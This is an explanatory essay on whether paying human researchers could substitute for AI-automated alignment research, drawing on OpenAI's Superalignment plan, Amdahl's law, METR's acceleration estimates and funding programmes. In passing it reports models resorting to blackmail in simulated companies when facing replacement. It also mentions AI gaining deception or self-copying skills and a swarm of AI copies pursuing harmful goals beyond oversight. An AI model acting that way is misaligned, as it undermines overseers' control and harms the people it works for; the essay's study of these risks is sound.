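# If AI Could Help with Alignment Research, Why Not Pay People to Do It Now?

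## The argument and what it assumes

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of it resembles other experimental work in computer science. For example, researchers train a language model, measure how often it flatters its users, then change the training and measure again. Some of it is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as attempts to define what it would mean for a machine to accept correction. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for the outputs that human raters prefer. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) argues that this method probably will not work on AI far more capable than people, because raters will no longer be able to evaluate its outputs.

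Many people who work on alignment hope that AI systems will do much of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the gradual handover of alignment research to AI agents as "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), the writer Michael Dickens found the same step in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in three more by individual researchers. The usual procedure is bootstrapping. Developers use present techniques to align a modest AI, which helps them find better techniques for aligning a more capable AI, and so on. People do most of the research at first and end up mostly supervising.

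The case for using AI to help with alignment research is largely about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, while the work of making them safe still depends on humans, who are "slow, and scarce". He expects the humans to run out of time unless little of that work turns out to be needed.

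### Four premises and two conclusions

An obvious objection is that whatever a modest AI could do for the field, a person could do too, and people are available for hire today. Spelled out, this pay-people-now argument has four premises:

1. The alignment tasks that a weak AI could usefully do are tasks that people can do.
2. Someone could pay people to do those tasks now.
3. The money is available.
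4. If the work mattered, someone would already have bought it.

In this argument, a weak AI is one that is no better than a competent person at the task and not capable enough to be dangerous.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that anyone who wanted a weak AI's contribution to alignment could have bought it already. Someone who also accepts premise 4 reaches a sceptical conclusion: the work is for sale and nobody has bought it, so it cannot be worth much, and AI help with alignment is overrated. Someone who rejects premise 4, because valuable work often goes unfunded, reaches a practical conclusion: companies and charities should pay people to do the work today instead of waiting for an AI to do it. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but they conflict over whether the unbought work is valuable, so a person can consistently hold both only about different tasks.

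Premise 1 is close to true by definition for any single task, but it doesn't address quantity. Even if a person could run one experiment, it might not be possible to find enough people to run fifty thousand. *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) contains a recent version of the premise. Anthropic had reported that its AI agents outperformed human researchers on an alignment task, and the essay suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may well be right, but someone would still have to pay for all those experiments and wait for the results.

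Premise 2 holds only if there are people who want the work and can learn it in time. The work must also exist already, and some of it doesn't. For example, people hired this year can't study the flaws of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

Dickens's essay bears on the other two premises. He points out that AI companies already employ many "human-level humans" and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. That supports premise 3, at least for the companies, which have the money and spend it on other research. It also weakens premise 4, because the companies say they must keep advancing capabilities to stay competitive, which has nothing to do with the value of alignment work. If competition is why they don't pay for the work, their failure to do so is poor evidence that it is unimportant.

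Dickens infers from this that a company that assigns few of its people to alignment will probably assign few of its human-level AIs to it as well, and he thinks capabilities will then outpace safety. A commenter on the essay replied that a constant share might be enough. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment both now and later, its alignment workforce will grow more capable as the problem gets harder. The commenter conceded that whether it grows capable fast enough depends on how hard alignment is relative to capabilities work.

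### "You can simply hire someone!"

The shortest form of the argument comes from a comment under *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* The commenter was criticising OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, and the company Conjecture, which planned AIs with humanlike and deliberately limited cognition. If either needed one human-level researcher so much, the commenter wrote, "you can simply hire someone!" The commenter was probably Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance. An earlier comment in the thread makes the same argument and links to the commenter's own essay, which recalls coordinating election observers in Moscow. That detail matches Samin's profile on the forum LessWrong.

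The commenter mainly objects to the move from one AI researcher to many, rather than calling for more hiring. A single human-level system at human speed might find an important zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about) every couple of months. Thousands of such systems, each running much faster, could read the world's public code, find thousands of flaws and break into almost anything. A lone system with a harmful goal would probably fail to achieve it, especially with people watching, but a large collection that no one fully oversees might succeed. In the commenter's view, showing that each part is harmless does not settle what goals the whole might pursue. A developer who runs one AI researcher has therefore gained nothing over hiring a person, and a developer who runs thousands needs to explain why the whole system is safe.

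The post's author was not too worried, replying that copies let a developer do more work but not qualitatively better work, and that ten copies of GPT-3 would be less capable and less dangerous than one GPT-4. Another reader asked why a cluster of human-level minds would start cooperating. The author's claim about copies has an implication that nobody in the thread discussed. If copies allow more work but never better work, they help alignment only where the field needs more work, and paying people would provide that too. The zero-day example also weakens the claim, because finding thousands of flaws takes more work than finding one, but not better work.

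### The dilemma

Both the comment and the longer argument rest on a dilemma. An AI weak enough to be safe adds only what people could add, but one strong enough to add more must be trustworthy. Making AI trustworthy is the problem its developers wanted help with.

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes trust as a chicken-and-egg problem and argues that the plan depends on whether an automated researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence. If the two are equally hard, developers have postponed the problem and now have two systems to align. The author thinks the researcher is probably somewhat easier, since its goal is narrower and its outputs are easier to evaluate, but also suspects that good alignment research requires roughly human-level general intelligence, which carries its own risks.

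Carlsmith is more hopeful. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike), meaning AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. This argument doesn't show that the MVP is easier to build. He believes it is much easier, but others dispute that. An alignment MVP would be far more capable than a weak AI, so the pay-people-now argument applies to it only in the sense that someone could hire top human experts instead, if there were enough of them.

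The dilemma also assumes that ability is a single quantity, so that an AI is either below people or above them. Real systems are better at some tasks than others. The 2023 post considers an AI that is less generally intelligent than people but better than them at spotting bugs, analysing data or proving theorems. Such a system might contribute something people could not and still be too limited to be dangerous. The post predicts only a modest gain from this, perhaps a doubling of researchers' productivity.

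### What might be in short supply

Whether hired people could do the work instead of an AI depends on what limits alignment research. There are four possible bottlenecks, and different tasks may have different ones.

Research is labor-limited when more hours of competent work of a known kind would speed it up. One example is labelling a model's internals. A researcher looks at one component of a neural network, notes which inputs activate it, writes a short description and moves on to the next of several million. A commenter under the 2023 post called it "easy mode" if alignment needs only millions of hours of work that people already know how to do. The argument for paying people now is strongest for this kind of research, because anyone could hire the labellers and the remaining questions are how much the work would cost and how long it would take.

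Research is insight-limited when progress depends on ideas that more hours of known work do not reliably produce. One example is designing a training method that rewards a model for telling the truth on matters its trainers cannot check, since the obvious methods reward whatever the trainers find convincing. Nobody knows how many researcher-years that needs, or whether another hundred would bring it closer. Money can pay for more attempts, and a weak AI, by definition no better than a competent person, can also supply more attempts, so both remedies look doubtful.

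The work is data-limited when an AI cannot do it well because there are too few good examples to learn from. This can happen, for example, when reviewing a proposal for a new line of alignment research. Carlsmith notes that the field is young, with few examples of what developers are looking for and few experts who can give feedback. The shortage hardly limits a human recruit, who can learn from a handful of papers and a good supervisor. This is a reason to pay people, and what they write would also make AIs more useful for research, because AI help depends on what people have already written.

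Finally, research is check-limited when the main constraint on progress is the ability to tell good results from bad ones. Suppose a team reports that a new model has no hidden goals, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the researcher John Wentworth argues that this is the main obstacle to any delegation. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client that ignorant cannot tell an expert from a charlatan, and cannot improve by trial and error because the failures go unnoticed. Wentworth is writing about AI, but his example is a client hiring a person, and a funder who cannot judge alignment research is in the same position. A later reviewer of his essay objected that checking an idea is generally easier than inventing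 it, so even a fairly ignorant client can get some value from outsourcing. A participant in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that if this is false for alignment, humans with good proposals will also struggle to convince anyone else to adopt them.

The time it takes to check work can also limit how much extra labor helps. In the 2023 post's example, a paper takes 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). An AI that wrote papers instantly would speed up the work only about a hundredfold, because someone would still have to spend an hour evaluating each paper. A very large staff of hired writers with the same evaluator would face the same limit.

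Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, which roughly indicates where checking the work will be the obstacle. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where people mainly check whether a clear measure improved, such as whether a model now gives fewer harmful answers on a fixed test. Normal science is harder to evaluate, because people must judge whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. He places much of alignment research in this category and is fairly optimistic about it, since people have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal proof can settle, so people can only think and argue about them. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching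 agreement. Some alignment research is also conceptual.

The same sorting applies to work done by hired people. A funder can pay strangers by results to raise a number, but needs competent reviewers to judge normal science, and has only other people's arguments to go on when judging conceptual work. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using the many resulting experiments to improve evaluation methods, which would make it safer to automate conceptual research. An advocate of paying people can fairly reply that human experimenters could start on those evaluation methods now. The remaining disagreement is about how much of this work the problem needs and how soon.

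Most replies to the pay-people-now argument grant that a person could do any one of the tasks but deny that this settles the matter. The last reply below instead denies that enough suitable people exist.

- An hour of an AI's work may cost far less than an hour of a trained researcher's.
- An AI works much faster than a person, which matters if the research has a deadline.
- A developer with one capable AI can run thousands of copies of it, and this scale was central to the case that Leike made for automation when he led alignment research at OpenAI.
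- A language model has broader knowledge than any one researcher, in a field that draws on mathematics, machine learning, philosophy and economics.
- Good alignment researchers are scarce: according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), OpenAI would have loved to hire more of them, but few great researchers were working on the problem.

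## OpenAI's Superalignment plan: automate the researchers or hire more

OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, named Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, as the team's leaders. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike later explained that this total included every chip the company could already use and every chip it had on order. The promise did not cover chips OpenAI bought afterwards.

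The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would run on large amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. To make the first such researcher trustworthy, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. It planned to have AI systems help with the evaluation, an approach called scalable oversight. The team then had to check the trained model, partly by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in the model's internals. To test the whole procedure, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its checks caught them.

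People would do this early work, and OpenAI used the announcement to recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. So OpenAI was already following the practical version of the pay-people-now argument for the first part of the problem, but it disagreed with the argument about the rest.

### Why not hire instead?

Leike gave his reasons in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. He pictured handing over one type of task after another, rather than replacing the team's members one by one, while the humans concentrated on whatever remained. Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. Leike expected the AI industry to automate those anyway. His own team would have to automate the decisions specific to alignment, such as which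 experiments would improve oversight or what to do after finishing a paper.

Filan remarked that this sounded like recruiting AI the way one recruits people. Leike agreed, but said that AI scales much better and faster, because you "buy more GPUs and then you have more AI". He returned to the comparison when discussing the alignment tax, the capability that developers give up to make a system safer. Leike said that a chatbot with a high tax loses customers to its rivals, but an automated alignment researcher has no such rivals, since "the real replacement is hiring more humans, which doesn't scale that well".

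The team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of 2023. He thought it was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years and expected it to grow instead through "millions of virtual people". If AI began to improve very quickly, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week, which he thought humans could not match.

None of this contradicts premise 1 of the pay-people-now argument. Leike's favourite example of a useful task was giving the AI a new paper and asking for next steps, as one might ask an excellent colleague. A person can do that, and OpenAI could have paid one to. His answer is that AI could do more of this work, and faster, so it depends on the prospect of getting enormous quantities of it. In 2023 that prospect was distant. His team had tried hard to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research, and he said it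 was "just not very useful".

### What would be left for it to solve?

Filan's main challenge was a version of the dilemma about weak and strong AI. A good alignment researcher has to be clever, creative, able to plan, and expert in how AI systems go wrong, which sounds like a dangerous combination in a machine. If OpenAI could make such a machine trustworthy, Filan asked, "do you even have any problems left for it to solve?"

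Leike first called the question empirical, because nobody knows in which order models will acquire their skills. A model might become useful for research before it became good at sustained deception or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and developers can measure both. When Filan asked again, Leike was not sure he understood the question. The third time, Leike answered directly and described a sequence of problems. Aligning a roughly human-level researcher would take extensions of existing methods. Aligning a superintelligence would be a different problem, because it would think much faster, work on every kind of task and produce more than people could inspect. Developers would also want more confidence than tests can provide, perhaps even mathematical guarantees. The automated researcher would reach the superintelligence problem only by bootstrapping, first aligning a somewhat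 more capable successor.

This answers Filan only if a human-level system is much easier to align than a superhuman one. People dispute that here, as they do for Carlsmith's alignment MVP. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitment of resources but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the approach, because he did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

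Leike also argued that the system would not need long-term goals, which are a large part of why a capable AI is frightening. It could do small tasks, and people could combine the results. Filan countered that working out what an aligned AI requires is much of the difficulty of alignment research, so it is hard to see how anyone could hand over 99.9% of the research without handing over that too. Leike replied that developers could describe the broader aim in the prompt and train the model on human judgements of whether a proposed direction looked promising, without waiting years to see how each project turned out.

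That reply relies on a person's judgement for the part of the work where judgement is least reliable. Leike believes that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it, though still not easy. He also told Filan that experts disagree about the most promising directions, and that asking alignment researchers to label examples would be very expensive because there are so few of them. If he is right about evaluation, a modest number of good judges could direct a great deal of AI work. They could direct human work just as well, so this step is no reason to prefer the AI until the volume becomes very large.

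### How much of the work must AI do?

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Amdahl's law shows why such high shares matter. Its full form also allows for the time that the AI takes:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *s* is how many times faster than a person the AI does its share *p* of the work. Suppose an AI takes over 90% of a project and does it ten times as fast as a person. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its former time, for a speedup of about 5.3. Making the AI faster still helps less and less. Even if its share takes no time at all, the humans' 10% remains, and the project goes only ten times as fast.

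In the table, the AI's share of the work is assumed to take no time. The table also shows how many extra people a team of 20 would need to match the same output, on the generous assumption that output rises in proportion to headcount. The last column shows how much human time is still needed for research that used to take people a 40-hour week.

| Share done by AI | Speedup | Extra hires to match it | Human time per former week |
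| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 20 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 180 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 1,980 | 24 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.998% | 50,000 | about 1 million | 3 seconds |

The bottom row is roughly what Leike's most ambitious figure, a thousand years of work in a week, requires. A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so one researcher would need a speedup of 52,000, with the AI doing about 99.998% of the work. If 20 people shared the human part, each would need a speedup of only 2,600, with the AI doing 99.96% of the work.

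In the upper rows, AI help looks a lot like hiring. A company that wants the equivalent of 20 more alignment researchers can try to hire 20, and a rich company could plausibly aim for 180, though that would be difficult. The argument for paying people now has real force here, and the choice depends on price, speed and the supply of suitable people. By the fourth row the comparison no longer holds, because nobody could recruit and train 20,000 alignment researchers in a few years, let alone a million.

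The last column shows how little time people have to check the AI's work in the lower rows. A person with four hours for each former week of research can read the results, question them and rerun something suspicious, but 2.4 minutes is only enough to read an abstract. The AI must then do nearly all of the checking as well as the research, and the developer has to trust it or trust other AIs to catch its mistakes. The scaling reply therefore defeats the pay-people-now argument most clearly where Filan's question is hardest to answer. Scalable oversight was supposed to solve this problem by letting people supervise much more AI work with a small amount of human judgement, and the team was set up partly to find out whether it could.

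This also has a consequence for hiring that neither Leike nor Filan drew. If people do the last 0.1% of the work and that part limits everything else, each additional person who can do it adds as much output as a thousand researchers did before. Automation would then make it valuable to train such people early, but training them only for tasks that AI is about to take over would be a mistake.

### Would a company spend its AI on alignment?

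The table shows how much AI could add to alignment research, but Dickens's objection about allocation is that a developer can use the same AI to make its models more capable. He doubts the counterargument that companies will change their priorities when human-level AI arrives because it will be close to dangerous. He argues that a company that intended to put safety first then could demonstrate it by doing so now. Its nearest rival will probably be only a few months behind at that point, and companies already use close competition as an excuse.

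Leike was more optimistic about the effect on the two fields. He told Filan that the alignment community is much smaller than the capabilities community, so alignment gains more if both benefit equally from automation. That is true if AI adds the same number of virtual researchers to each field, because the smaller field then grows by a larger proportion. But if AI multiplies everyone's output by ten, the ratio between the fields stays the same.

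The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in a comment to Dickens that a constant share might be enough, and gave reasons why automation might favor alignment at a fixed share. Safety research seems to depend more on labor and less on computing power than capabilities research does, and some of it is pure theory that needs no computing power. Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as models grow, whereas capabilities research has no such end point.

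Dickens agreed that a constant share might suffice but thought it probably would not. He noted that Anthropic says it must build frontier models to do safety research on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory can do much of the job. Another reader noted that some safety work needs a lot of chips. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had written that finding every feature in one of their models (roughly, every concept it represents internally) would take far more computing power than training the model had. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for alignment work that needs little besides thinking time, which is also the work a funder could most easily pay people to do.

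Another argument for automation is that GPUs are easier to reassign than people. Leike has argued that once AI does much of the research, a company whose alignment methods are falling behind can assign more GPUs to them instead of asking colleagues to drop projects they are excited about. If he is right, how companies now divide human researchers between alignment and other work is a poor guide to how they will divide AI labor. Some readers of Dickens's essay added that companies have commercial reasons to fix certain alignment problems, such as models that obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

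OpenAI could evidently find people for alignment work when a commercial product needed it. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT succeeded, the work of aligning the company's current products spread across many teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, possibly several hundred. The team working on problems that had not yet appeared had about 20.

### The end of the team

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved the team. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a *TIME* profile, Leike accused OpenAI of failing to provide the computing power his team needed, despite its public pledge of 20%. He joined Anthropic, where his team is also trying to align an automated alignment researcher.

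The team's fate is weak evidence about whether the technical plan would have worked, since Leike expected building the automated researcher to take about three years and the team lasted less than one. It is better evidence about allocation. OpenAI had made a public promise that was easy to measure, and by Leike's account it still did not deliver. That counts somewhat against Leike's argument that chips are easy to reassign, and against Greenblatt's argument, which depends on the alignment share holding steady under commercial pressure. This is only one company's failure, but it is the closest the allocation objection has come to being tested.

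It also does little to support the advice to hire more people. Leike said the team was short of chips, and additional researchers would have had to share them.

### How much AI was speeding up research by late 2026

Interest in automating alignment research continued after the Superalignment team ended. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced AI agents that train models to be less deceptive and less sycophantic. They cited Leike and Sutskever's announcement and, like them, wrote that frontier labs may eventually let such agents automate alignment research. However, the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside a company is about capabilities research rather than alignment research.

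Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding period, which began in March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

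The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the result surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

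A doubling may sound like something that a company could get by hiring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it is not. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and her calculation goes from the pace of progress back to the amount of labor behind it:

1. A model's capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate *c*, the algorithms' old growth rate *a* must rise by a factor of 2 + *c*/*a* to double the total. Cotra puts this factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
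2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that progress varies with the square root of each, labor must rise by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is close. But the answer is sensitive to the second step. If labor counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, an algorithmic speedup of 2.5 times would require about 4 times the labor instead of 6.25.

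By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift corresponds to the 90% row of the table, where it seemed conceivable that a team of 20 could hire 180 more people instead of using AI. Cotra objects that ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one. She compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it "by hiring any number of people". If output grew only with the square root of headcount, a tenfold gain would take a hundred times the staff, or 1,980 new colleagues for the team of 20. Hiring can therefore probably replace AI over a narrower range than the table suggests.

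Uplift figures can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output. Thomas Kwa, whose assumptions some colleagues at METR dispute, considers a case where coding had been half of researchers' work and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work alongside it. Even if coding took no time, researchers could then at most double their other work, so code output could at most double too. An eightfold rise suggests that they now write a good deal of code they would once have considered not worth the effort, which would mean that research output rose much less than eightfold.

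METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, avoids this problem by fixing the task. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. This measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI, and scoring it requires only measuring time.

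Alignment research includes plenty of engineering of this kind, and there is no obvious reason AI should speed it up less in a safety team than in a capabilities team. If Greenblatt is right that safety research depends less on computing power, extra labor, whether from AI or new recruits, should even help it more than it helps capabilities research. But the decisions that Leike wanted his team to automate, about what to study and which results to believe, can't be scored by a simple measure such as time. He has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

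## Grants and fellowships: does money produce more alignment research?

Charities, governments and companies were paying for more human alignment researchers while OpenAI was planning to build automated ones. Their experience is evidence about whether suitable people are available to do the work (premise 2 of the pay-people-now argument) and whether the money exists (premise 3).

### The size of the field

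*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates how many full-time researchers each one has. The total was about 600 in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The best-fitting curve grows by 21% a year, which would put the total at around 750 by the end of 2026.

The figure is rough. It covers AI safety in general, including security and tests for dangerous abilities, and the list includes Apart Research twice. It also leaves out people who work on safety outside safety organisations, such as many academics. A critic in the comments thought this omission was the largest error, so the true number is probably higher.

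The number of people working on alignment specifically depends on how alignment is defined. *PSA*, a mid-2026 forum post by two people who work in other areas of AI safety, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, and named only a handful of groups. A commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, counting those who study oversight, interpretability or the honesty of current models. The commenter and the posters disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones.

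Funding has grown quickly. The largest charitable funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In early 2025, it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough (*A Call for AI Safety Research*). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in a single calendar year. One of them was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July 2026, a month after Resolution started.

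### Three programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and awarded £27 million to 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Some recipients are established researchers in other fields, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. The recipients only learned of their awards in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

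MATS is a fellowship that pairs people starting out in AI safety with experienced researchers for about twelve weeks. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its admissions data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. In a fundraising post, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. If that pays for twelve weeks, a year of research at the same rate costs about $177,000. Kidd also reported that 80% of fellows from before 2025 now work on AI safety, and that 10% have founded a safety organisation or team. Some of them would have done so anyway, since MATS applicants already want this kind of career.

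Anthropic runs a four-month programme for engineers and researchers, which requires no doctorate or machine learning experience. In the cohorts that started in mid-2026, Anthropic paid each fellow $3,850 a week and provided about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $380,000 for a year of research, excluding mentors' time. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Some of their results are well known. One group found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it to another model through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. Another put 16 leading models in simulated companies, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

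| Programme | Applicants | Places | Approximate cost | Outcomes so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 projects | £450,000 per project | too early to say |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | $177,000 per researcher-year | 80% of fellows from before 2025 work on AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | not given | over 200 | $380,000 per researcher-year | over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |

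These costs make premise 3 look sound, at least for the amount of labor that hiring could plausibly supply. If AI did 90% of the work on a team of 20 people, the team would need 180 more people to match that output without AI. At $380,000 each, they would cost about $68 million a year. The Resolution grant alone could pay them for more than two years. Experienced researchers would cost more, but the total would still be small for a large AI company.

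### Money, mentors or senior researchers?

Premise 2 is harder to judge. The Alignment Project and MATS both turned away more than nine in ten applicants, so plenty of people want to do this work, but it is less clear whether the rejected applicants could do it well. According to *MATS fellow selection*, the information MATS had from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they then did. Because selection is this noisy, applicants just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it, and MATS put 63 of those just below on a waiting list. However, mentors rate only the fellows they accept, so the data can't show how someone near the bottom of the pool would have done.

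MATS nevertheless described reducing the risks from AI as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges" in its call for the autumn 2026 cohort. This is easier to reconcile with 2,200 applicants if the people in short supply are those who can lead research. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At Anthropic, mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them. Every junior place therefore takes up some of a senior researcher's time, and a grant can't produce more senior researchers within a few months. Kidd described MATS as "well-funded" and hoped to add a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

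Funders describe a similar problem. Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to make small grants as they see fit, says in *Regranting in 2026* that everyone expects a lot of Anthropic and OpenAI money to reach AI safety soon, but that "there's a lack of good opportunities". It also expects funders to have trouble matching the money to the right people, because a foundation that wants to make more grants must first hire and train people it trusts to choose them. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries so they can compete for top talent, and to spend more on computing. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $52 million of the grant depends on Resolution meeting hiring targets and on its need for computing power. The hiring condition suggests that the funder is not sure the money will produce more researchers.

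The Alignment Project is a partial exception. Of the 101 applicants who reached its shortlist, 41 received nothing. AISI said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. It gives no reason, so this might reflect a shortage of money, staff, or enthusiasm for the format. Whatever the reason, some academics with plausible projects still lack funding.

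Another option is to pay a few exceptional people far more. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant seriously proposed paying the mathematician Terence Tao ten million dollars to work on alignment. Others replied that people had already offered leading academics more than $500,000 a year, though not on a large scale, and that academic computer scientists often refuse such offers. One suggested that status motivates them more than money does. A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, said its hiring was weak because it lacked strong managers and so never put much effort into recruitment.

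Another participant thought the proposal overlooked the more basic problem that there isn't much well-defined work to pay for. A research group can use very clever people who just want a good salary only if someone knows enough to tell whether they are helping. Progress is then limited by the ability to check people's work, and this applies to a mathematician paid ten million dollars at least as much as to a fellow on a twelve-week program.

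### Does more research mean more progress?

The amount of published research has grown. A language model that read the title and abstract of every paper at three leading machine learning conferences classified 48 as AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025, while the staff of safety organisations only doubled. Of the safety papers in the first two of the 2026 conferences, only about one in six had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some connections, but most of the growth seems to come from researchers whom no safety funder recruited. This supports premise 2, because it means that many competent people will work on safety when the subject fits their field. It also means that funders aren't responsible for much of the growth.

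Papers are a poor measure of progress, and the other available measures are worse. Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, an interpretability group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that its stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, because a large grant followed. That shows the regrantors were good at spotting a group other funders would like, but it doesn't show whether the group has made progress on alignment.

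Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that adding researchers may not bring a solution to alignment much closer. He wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with enough vision to lead research pursues a new direction, which does little to speed up anyone else. Adding John Wentworth, for instance, did not make Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano much faster, and those two had not sped each other up either. Soares thought good support staff and a few like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed. He had tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

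He illustrated the worry with a model he admitted was crude. It assumes every leader's approach succeeds after exactly 30 years, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, no matter how many others join.

One commenter objected to the fixed 30 years. Suppose instead that an approach has the same chance of succeeding in any year, and takes 30 years on average. With *n* independent approaches, the expected wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. Ten researchers who ignore one another then do exactly as well as ten who stack perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that this fails if every approach needs some minimum time. Say that each one takes at least 10 years and then another 20 on average. The expected wait is now 10 + 20/*n* years:

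- One approach takes 30 years.
- Ten approaches take 12 years.
- A hundred approaches take 10.2 years.

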